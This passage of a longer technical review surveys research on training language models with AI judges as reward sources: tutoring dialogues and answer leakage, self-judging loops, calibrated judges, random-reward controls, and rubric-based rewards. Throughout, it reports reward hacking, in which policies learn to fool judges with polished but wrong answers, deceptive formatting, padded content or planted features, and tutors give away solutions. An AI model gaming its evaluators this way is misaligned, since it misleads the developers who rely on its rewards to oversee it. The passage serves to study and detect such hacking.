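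Macina and colleagues conclude that a better test can stop the tutor from being rewarded for giving away solutions, but that a tutor doesn't unlearn a behavior that isn't penalized. This follows from group-based training, which compares each dialogue's reward with the group's average. Suppose the tutor gives away the solution in 10 of 16 dialogues about a problem, and all 16 receive a reward of 0.24. None is above or below average, so training doesn't make the tutor give away solutions less often. If the 10 dialogues fail the gate and receive −0.2 instead, the group's average falls to −0.035. The other six are now 0.275 above average, so training reinforces them.

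The experiment supports this account but doesn't fully establish it. The untrained tutor can't serve as a baseline, because it used up its token limit on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message in 70% of its turns. Training without the gates may therefore have either preserved an existing tendency to tell or strengthened it. Telling may even have slightly increased the reward, since the version without gates used less private reasoning (398 tokens per turn, compared with 544) and the reward penalizes reasoning beyond 512 tokens.

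Testing the student on a new problem also seems to reduce leakage, although the researchers credit the gates. When the student was tested on the original problem, the tutor gave away the solution in 47% of dialogues, even with both gates in place. The student can pass that test by repeating a leaked answer, so leaks that the judge misses can still raise the tutor's reward.

The evidence for hiding the tutor's words is weaker. The version that left them visible sent empty messages in 27% of its turns, and 40% of its dialogues ran out of space before they ended. An empty message can't leak anything, so that version's 13% leakage rate is not comparable with the others.

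### Checks from outside the reward

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which measured leakage in these tests, never contributed to the reward. It judged that the four trained tutors, from smallest to largest, gave away the solution in 31%, 25%, 32% and 9% of dialogues. Gemini did so in 5% when it acted as the tutor. Leakage fell clearly only in the 14-billion-parameter tutor, from 98% before training to 32% after. The largest tutor's rate was 9% both before and after training.

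Some of the leaks may remain because the training judge missed them. By the researchers' argument, a leak that passes the gate carries no penalty, so training would not discourage it.

Leakage rates from different studies can't be compared directly, because the teams used different judges and gave the tutor different instructions. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B tutor leaked in 29% of dialogues in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test and in 93% in Macina and colleagues' newer test. A trained TutorRL model leaked in 83% of dialogues in the newer test, far above the rates its developers had measured with any positive penalty.

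The trained tutors did well on outside benchmarks, with some exceptions. On MathDial, the smallest tutor's win rate against human teachers rose from 30% to 78% and the largest one's from 82% to 89%. On a second collection of teaching dialogues, the largest tutor's win rate fell from 84% to 82%. A learned reward model, rather than people, judged the wins. This model was not used in training, but it comes from a benchmark that all three researchers had helped create, so it may reflect their own view of good teaching.

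On TutorMoments, a benchmark from another team that uses a different student model, training raised the largest tutor's score for avoiding excessive help from 0.52 to 0.76. But when the prompt included the benchmark's criteria, the untrained model scored 0.81 and the trained one 0.86. Prompting can therefore achieve much of what training did, at least for a developer who knows what to ask for.

PEARL also had experienced teachers compare complete dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them. They preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one about 66% of the time, with ties counted as half.

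### One simulated student

The comparison with and without gates uses one training run per version, one tutor size and one student model. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems, but not for variation between training runs.

The student's gain is also a poor way to rank tutors. In Macina and colleagues' test, every competent tutor produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29. The two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues produced 0.13 and 0.14, and the untrained small tutor, whose messages were mostly empty, produced 0.10. Much of the gain apparently comes from the student's own attempts during the conversation, so a tutor can earn reward while saying nothing of substance. The researchers also saw this during development.

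The choice of simulated student may affect what a tutor learns. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a model to imitate chess students and used it to reward a tutor. In a study with people, this tutor did better than one whose reward came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. The imitation model also had two extra scoring components that read the tutor's explanations, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the more realistic student. Chang and colleagues tested their trained tutor with two student simulators that were not used in its training. It scored 11 and 15 points higher than the untrained model with these simulators, and 13 points higher with the original one.

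Training a tutor on cooperative simulated students also leaves out students who just want the answer. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), Zhao, Knežević and Käser found that when simulated students pressed for the answer, TutorRL's tutor gave it away in about 75% of conversations, the same rate as its untrained base model.

A reward that covers a single problem can also make a tutor drop good teaching practices. After Eduardo's training, the largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 22% of its moves, up from 9%, but it stopped assigning independent work. The benefit of gradually withdrawing help appears over many problems, and in this set-up each dialogue ends after one.

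Results with real students can differ from those with simulated ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which students helped by Google's tutoring model LearnLM were about 10 percentage points more likely to succeed on the next unit than students given a fixed hint. The comparison covered only students who went on to that unit the same day. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, two versions of LearnLM had raised a simulated student's success rate on the same problem by only 1.5 and 4.3 points, so a developer who chose a tutor by that measure would have ranked LearnLM last. The trial may have used another version, though, and its students were learning different material.

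## Models that judge their own answers

The judges of hints and tutoring usually had evidence beyond the policy's output, such as a reference answer or a student's test results. In self-judging, the judge is the policy or a copy of it and often has only that output to go by, so the grading is circular.

Suppose a model is trained with itself as the judge, and it calculates the average speed of a trip driven at 60 km/h out and 40 km/h back as 50 km/h. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the slower leg takes longer. The model makes the same error when judging, so it accepts 50, and training then makes the mistake more likely. A judge from another developer might not make this error, but without a reference answer, it also has to either solve the problem or rely on how convincing the answer looks.

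Self-judging can still work if checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, it is quicker to confirm that 53 × 79 is 4,187 than to find the two prime factors of 4,187.

### The first self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no numerical reward because it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

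After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 20.4% of the time, up from 9.9%. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings of two answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. Most of its improvement as a judge had come earlier, when the grading examples raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

But the answers more than doubled in length, and automated judges tend to prefer long answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues also compared some answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. They left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking.

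### Acceptance rises and accuracy does not

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou ran a similar loop on GSM8K and added a hidden check that compared final answers with the known ones. The main policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. DPO trained the policy to prefer its accepted answers to its rejected ones. The main runs went through this loop twice.

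Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and required it to answer in a short fixed format. This deliberately kept accuracy low, so that there would be many wrong answers the judge could accept.

On 1,319 new problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy reached 74 points. In longer runs with five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

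The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but in one of the three runs the share of incorrect answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. By then, the judge's acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was correct, because about 21% of accepted answers were correct, barely more than the share among all answers.

Since the policy and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more convincing. To test this, Zhou had the untrained model judge the trained policy's wrong answers. It accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers had become more convincing to it. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out, contained arithmetic mistakes, and were shorter on average than those it had accepted before.

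In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known answer and changed nothing else. The gap between the judge's scores and true accuracy moved by less than one point, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict, not from DPO or the training problems. But even with this perfect reward, accuracy rose by only three points. The training loop was so short that it left little room to learn, so the flat accuracy in the main runs is weak evidence that a model can't learn anything from judging its own answers.

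### How large the gap can become

The judge–truth gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so it cannot exceed the share of outputs that are wrong:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

This holds for any judge, so no experiment could contradict it. What Zhou's experiments add is how close training came to the limit.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
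|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, grade-school problems, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, the same | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, grade-school problems, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

With reasoning on, the same 4B model made far fewer mistakes, and the gap shrank to a ninth of its former size. A lenient judge is therefore less of a risk when the policy mostly solves its training problems. But reinforcement learning is most useful on problems the policy often fails, where the limit is high.

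A low accuracy makes a large gap possible without making it certain. When Llama-3.1-8B was both policy and judge, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and training inflated its verdicts less. Zhou therefore proposes a risk score that a developer can calculate before training:

risk = false-positive rate × (1 − accuracy)

The risk score is the share of all outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. It is much like Lyu and colleagues' exposure, but covers all wrong answers together. The score separates safe set-ups from dangerous ones but ranks similar ones poorly. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the 8B model had the lowest risk, about 0.30, but ended with the second-largest gap. Its judge started as the strictest of the four, accepting 44% of wrong answers, and finished by accepting 93%.

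### Judges from other families accept the same mistakes

Zhou gave the 4B policy's answers to four other judges that had played no part in the training. If the policy had learned only its own judge's quirks, a judge from another developer would reject the new mistakes.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
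| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although Llama's rate rose by only nine percentage points. Even a panel that required unanimity accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers across three runs. In the run with the lowest rate, it accepted 55% of wrong answers and only 64% of correct ones, so its verdict hardly distinguished right from wrong.

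If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. The panel accepted 55%, so overlap between the judges' mistakes explains only eight percentage points. Most of the problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers by itself, even though training had used only one of the judges.

Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plain and half look polished, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the plain ones and 90% of the polished ones. All three accept a plain answer 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and a polished one 73% of the time (0.9³), so the panel's false-positive rate is about 37%. If training makes every wrong answer look polished, the rate rises to 73%, even though the judges are the same.

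A panel also becomes more likely to accept an answer when each judge does under any other rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, such as a majority vote or an average of scores. Adding judges can still help if each sometimes rejects a polished answer. Ten judges that each independently accept such an answer 90% of the time would all accept it only 35% of the time. But this benefit disappears as each judge's acceptance rate approaches 100%, and requiring all ten to accept would also reject many correct answers. This account does not apply to a judge that notices the arithmetic mistakes, because polish would not make it accept the answer. The errors of the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also overlapped, so much that the panel was worth only about two independent judges.

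When Zhou used the unanimous panel as the reward, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the policy's accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. With Llama alone judging a Qwen policy, the gap after training was 40 points, compared with 61 for self-judging on the same 128 test problems. A judge from another model family can therefore reduce the inflation, but the remaining gap is still large.

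### Answering before comparing

Zhou then tried to make the judge solve the problems itself. When told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. In the version that worked, the judge had to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two, and could accept only if they matched. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2% on 128 problems. Both versions of the prompt included the policy's answer.

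Completely hiding the policy's answer worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

The reason is simple. If the policy's answer is wrong and the judge's answer matches it, then the judge's answer is wrong too. The judge can therefore accept a wrong answer only on a problem that it has got wrong itself, which gives

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

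The 4B judge solved 93% of the problems on its own, so the limit was 7%. The measured rate was lower because the judge had to make the same mistake as the policy, and there are many ways to get a problem wrong.

This argument holds only if the judge reaches its answer independently. If it copies the policy's answer, it can be wrong far more often than when it works alone. The accuracy in the formula must also be the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy fails, which tend to be the hard ones. A judge that solves 93% of all problems but only 70% of the ones the policy fails would have a limit of 30%. In self-judging, the policy and the judge may also make identical mistakes, as in the average-speed example, which can bring the rate much closer to the limit but not above it.

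Zhou uses the limit to test whether a judge is independent. The judge told to recompute the solution accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, ten times the limit for a judge with 93% accuracy, so it was either influenced by the answer it was shown or not recomputing the solution at all. The ordinary judge's replies were limited to 256 tokens, and the format put the score before the explanation. If the recomputing judge had the same restrictions, it may have had little room to work out a solution.

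The judge was also much better at the problems than the policy, although both were the same 4B model. The policy, with its reasoning switched off, solved about 21% of the problems, while the judge solved 93% when it answered them itself. In ordinary training the policy would reason too, so a judge made from the same model would be no better at the problems.

Solving a problem before judging answers to it does not help a weak judge. In a test on programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge chose one, with no training involved. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the share of its picks that it accepted was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. Solving the problem first widened this gap to 64 points, because the model's own solutions were mostly wrong. With the 8B model as judge, solving first narrowed the gap from 38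 points to 23.

Zhou also trained the policy with rewards from the judge that could not see the policy's answer. Across three short runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same. The method needs final answers that software can match, so it does not directly apply to essays or advice.

When a judge answers a problem independently and rewards outputs that agree, its answer takes the place of the reference answer. Majority voting uses the most common answer among the policy's own samples in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong outputs seldom matched a wrong majority. This protection can fade as the policy's outputs become more alike. In another study, the share of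 correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In a third study, obtaining correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented such a collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately instead of at random.

### Two of five Gemma runs stayed clean

Most of Zhou's evidence comes from Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and from DPO. DPO learns from pairs of answers and may behave differently from GRPO. To test another model family, Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points and accuracy did not change. In the other two, acceptance did not rise.

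In the three inflated Gemma runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit also rose, from 14% to between 40% and 44%, while in the two clean runs it was 12% and 23%. In the Qwen runs, however, the wrong answers that the judge accepted got shorter, so length alone is not a reliable warning sign. All five Gemma runs used the same starting model and settings, so one clean run does not show that a set-up is safe.

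### When an answer is easy to check

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had better results with GRPO in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, later retitled *RLSR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the player can make 19 as (7 × 3) − 2. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model and was given only the policy's final expression.

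The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt. Later, the policies learned to game the judge under three of the prompts, and the reward no longer tracked the true score. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20% over the starting model, which matched the improvement when a program checked the answers.

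Countdown suits self-judging because the judge only has to evaluate one expression and compare the result with the target. In Zhou's experiments, the answers came with little working, so the judge had to solve each problem again to check the answer.

All four prompts looked sound at first, but three later failed. The researchers could tell which one stayed sound only because a program could check every answer. On a task that really needs a model judge, a developer would have seen rewards rise with all four prompts and could not have told which three had failed.

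Simonds and colleagues also tried integrals, which are often easier to check than to solve because the judge can differentiate the answer. On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The policy still improved, although the false-positive rate rose slowly. In another run, the model wrote its own practice problems as well as judging its solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which the researchers report as an 8% improvement. The result is rather imprecise because the exam has only 20 problems, each worth five percentage points.

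In another run, GPT-4o judged a stronger policy, which improved from 50% to 67% on this exam even though GPT-4o scored only 42%. The judge and policy were different models, but the result supports the idea that a judge can be useful on problems it cannot solve. GPT-4o was also much less sensitive to prompt wording than the 7B judge, which policies quickly learned to fool with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations.

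### A large judge with no answer key

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge that had no reference answers. The judge came from Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger model than the policy, Qwen3-1.7B. Their experiment therefore separates the problem of missing reference answers from the problem of a policy grading itself.

The judge reads a solution and gives the probability that its final answer is correct, without writing any text. The software asks twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and averages the two probabilities p. It then adjusts the average so that, of the answers scored 0.8, about 80% should be correct:

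reward = σ(1.036 × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − 0.556)

Here σ turns the result back into a probability. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of about 0.71. The researchers chose the two constants using 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training.

They trained the policy for 100 steps with each of four rewards and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

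| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin toss | 72.8% |
| Ordinary 27B judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated 27B judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The ordinary judge in the table had the same base model, prompt and adjustment procedure as the special judge, but the software read its probabilities from its prediction of the next word. Each reward was tested in only one run, so the ordinary judge's 1.3-point deficit could be chance, and the experiment doesn't show that the special judge, which the researchers' company built, trains a better policy. It does show that a large judge can nearly match an answer key on these problems.

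The calibrated judge's average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training and showed no sign of inflation. The researchers also trained on 1,758 harder problems, which the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge became overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. MATH500 accuracy rose to 74.1% with the judge's rewards, compared with 75.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards, a difference that could be due to chance.

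Because 83% of the answers to these hard problems were wrong, there was as much room for a gap as in Zhou's main experiment. Yet the judge marked only 9% to 10% of the wrong answers correct throughout the 50 steps. It was strict from the start and could read the policy's full reasoning, which probably left few judging mistakes for training to reinforce. But 50 steps is a short run, and Huang and colleagues' policy began to exploit its answer checker only after about 450 steps.

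### Why researchers include a coin-toss reward

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because a coin toss is unrelated to the quality of an output, so the expected advantage of every output is zero and the updates should cancel out on average. A developer who trained this model with a worthless judge and compared the result only with the untrained model could have reported that the judge worked well.

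Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposed cause is clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a word's probability. Clipping may make random updates favor what the model already does often, and this model often reasons in a code-like style that suits mathematics.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards improved the Qwen model's results on MATH-500 but did little for Llama or harmed it. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. An unsuitable prompt format had also lowered the model's starting score, so part of the apparent improvement was recovery from that.

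*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change a model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. This change can affect accuracy even though the rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect also depends on the starting model and the prompt. If a model can already produce useful behavior in response to a prompt, some random updates will strengthen that behavior.

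A developer can use the control without settling this dispute. Training the same policy on the same problems, with coin tosses in place of the judge's verdicts, measures how much of a gain would have happened anyway. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the coin tosses produced a gain of 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance, so about four of the 4.65 points gained with the calibrated judge came from its verdicts. Simonds and colleagues did not run this control. Their three gamed prompts are a partial substitute on Countdown, because training with them ended in poor scores, but there is nothing similar for the integrals.

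### Social and moral questions

Many questions about people have answers that no program can check. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on four such tasks. One of their comparison methods rewarded the policy according to its own verdicts. In their new method, a fixed copy of the starting model looked for evidence that would favor one of two conflicting answers over the other. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, it might check whether the speaker's tone contradicted the words. The policy earned a reward for the answer with the most evidence in its favor.

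| Task | Score before training | Rewarded by its own verdict | Rewarded by evidence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing intentions | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Recognizing sentiment | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Recognizing humor | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| Following a user's preferences | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

Direct self-judging helped a little on three tasks and hurt performance on humor. The evidence tests did better than direct self-judging on all four tasks, without using a stronger model or labels. A self-judge seems more useful when it checks something specific in the material than when it gives a general opinion of an answer.

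The judge stayed fixed in these evidence tests and in the Countdown experiment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), the policy was its own judge, so the judge changed at every training step. The policy, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, wrote eight arguments about each of a set of moral dilemmas from classic novels. It then compared every pair of arguments twice, once in each order. If its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.

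The researchers tested the judge before and after training on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated. On the pairs it could decide both times, it agreed with people about as often as before, 82% of the time. But the share of pairs it could not decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. If the same happened with the policy's own arguments, the reward would have become less informative as training went on. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment the judge had slightly improved, so a judge that shares the policy's parameters can get better or worse during training.

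As an adviser, the policy became more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas depended on the order of the options in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its judgment did not improve in the same way. In everyday disputes, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44%, down from 45%). It also accepted a user's framing of the problem more often, and its accuracy in choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

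This training reduced the dependence on order, so it succeeded if consistency is the independent check when no correct answer is available. Putting four examples in the prompt, without training, reduced that dependence further, to 2.1%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not train a policy against a fixed judge, so they can't tell whether the changes came from self-judging or from rewarding persuasive arguments in general.

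## Rubric judges in tasks without a checkable answer

When a task has no checkable answer, as with medical advice or an explanation of a research field, a developer can still give the judge something specific to check by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early study of the method, had a language model write the rubrics from reference answers and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the software turns the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

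reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

Suppose someone asks how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) a healthy adult can take in a day. A short answer gives a limit of 4 grams, in doses of up to 1 gram at least four hours apart, and warns that more can damage the liver. A long answer gives the same limit and warning and adds advice about cold remedies and pharmacists, but also falsely claims that taking all 4 grams at once is safe. The table shows how both score on a made-up rubric.

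| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the limit of 4 grams a day | 5 | met | met |
| Warns of liver damage | 3 | met | met |
| Mentions that cold remedies may contain the same drug | 3 | unmet | met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist if unsure | 2 | unmet | met |
| Undesirable: recommends more than 4 grams a day | 4 | avoided | avoided |
| Reward | | 0.71 | 1.00 |

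The long answer is dangerous, but the judge correctly gives it full marks because no criterion mentions the size of a single dose. In other cases the judge misapplies a sound rubric, for example by accepting a vague remark about side effects as a warning about the liver. A more accurate judge would fix only the second problem, so it helps to measure the two separately.

### Criteria that the judge wrongly credits

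In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same outputs with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in the reward. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from how the judges applied the rubric.

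Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were criteria it wrongly marked as met, which made up 10% of all its verdicts in medicine and 20% in science.

To see what the policy was learning, the researchers compared versions of it 25 training steps apart. They looked only at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited:

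exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's score kept rising, while the panel's leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, the rate rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the small one.

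Part of the climb may not come from gaming. If the policy has really learned to meet a criterion, the judge newly credits it once, but the judge can newly credit a borderline criterion many times by withdrawing and restoring credit. As real learning slows, borderline criteria make up a larger share of the new credits.

Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, are separate evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, which doesn't match its table of scores.) With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

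The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of three required symptoms. In 35%, it credited a point the answer left unstated or unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions.

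The panel can be wrong too. Against about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, within that range, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. GPT-4o-mini is probably the worse judge, but when GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, it isn't clear which is right. Some of the exploitation that remained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge may therefore be the panel's error.

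### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalization gap = log probability without the rubric − log probability with it

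Both terms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, because the answers came from the prompt that included the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write if it could see the criteria. (The measure of how much a solver relied on a hint used the same comparison.)

This is a good target by the panel's standards. The untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could read them and 0.25 when it could not. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised its score above 0.38 when it could not read them.

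In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with GPT-4o-mini it did not show that training should stop. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

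The gap compares the policy with its own attempt to follow the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric has the wrong criteria.

### Good judges with poor rubrics

To test the rubrics themselves, the researchers asked the three panel models to compare answers from the medical policy before and after it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when they didn't. The table gives their average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

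| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors and other faults. During training, the policy's score on the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the extra content added 13.4 points to the total score and the extra faults subtracted 0.2 points.

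*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two others require a brief answer that sticks to the age range.

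The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. Those instructions closely describe the trained policy's weakness. The drop in the overall score was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41.

A stronger training judge also reduced this damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the best of the four trained policies, which was trained on science, beat its untrained version on only 38% of prompts when the judge had no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown only a correlation between the rubric weights and the decline.

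Some rubric flaws do more harm than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete rubrics lowered results gradually, while rubrics with reversed criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9. In another study they cite, policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when trained on rubrics written with them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such flaws before training begins.

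### Planting a bias to date the start of hacking

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of an essay or a piece of advice, so it is hard to say when a policy began to game its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they add one known bias to an ordinary rubric score:

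reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the output and 0 if it doesn't. The feature is a set of specific words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. For each feature, the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B.

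The researchers define the start of hacking as the point when two smoothed measures have both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the full reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common start date. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Starting step (range) | Detector's estimate |
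|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health, specific words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, specific words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
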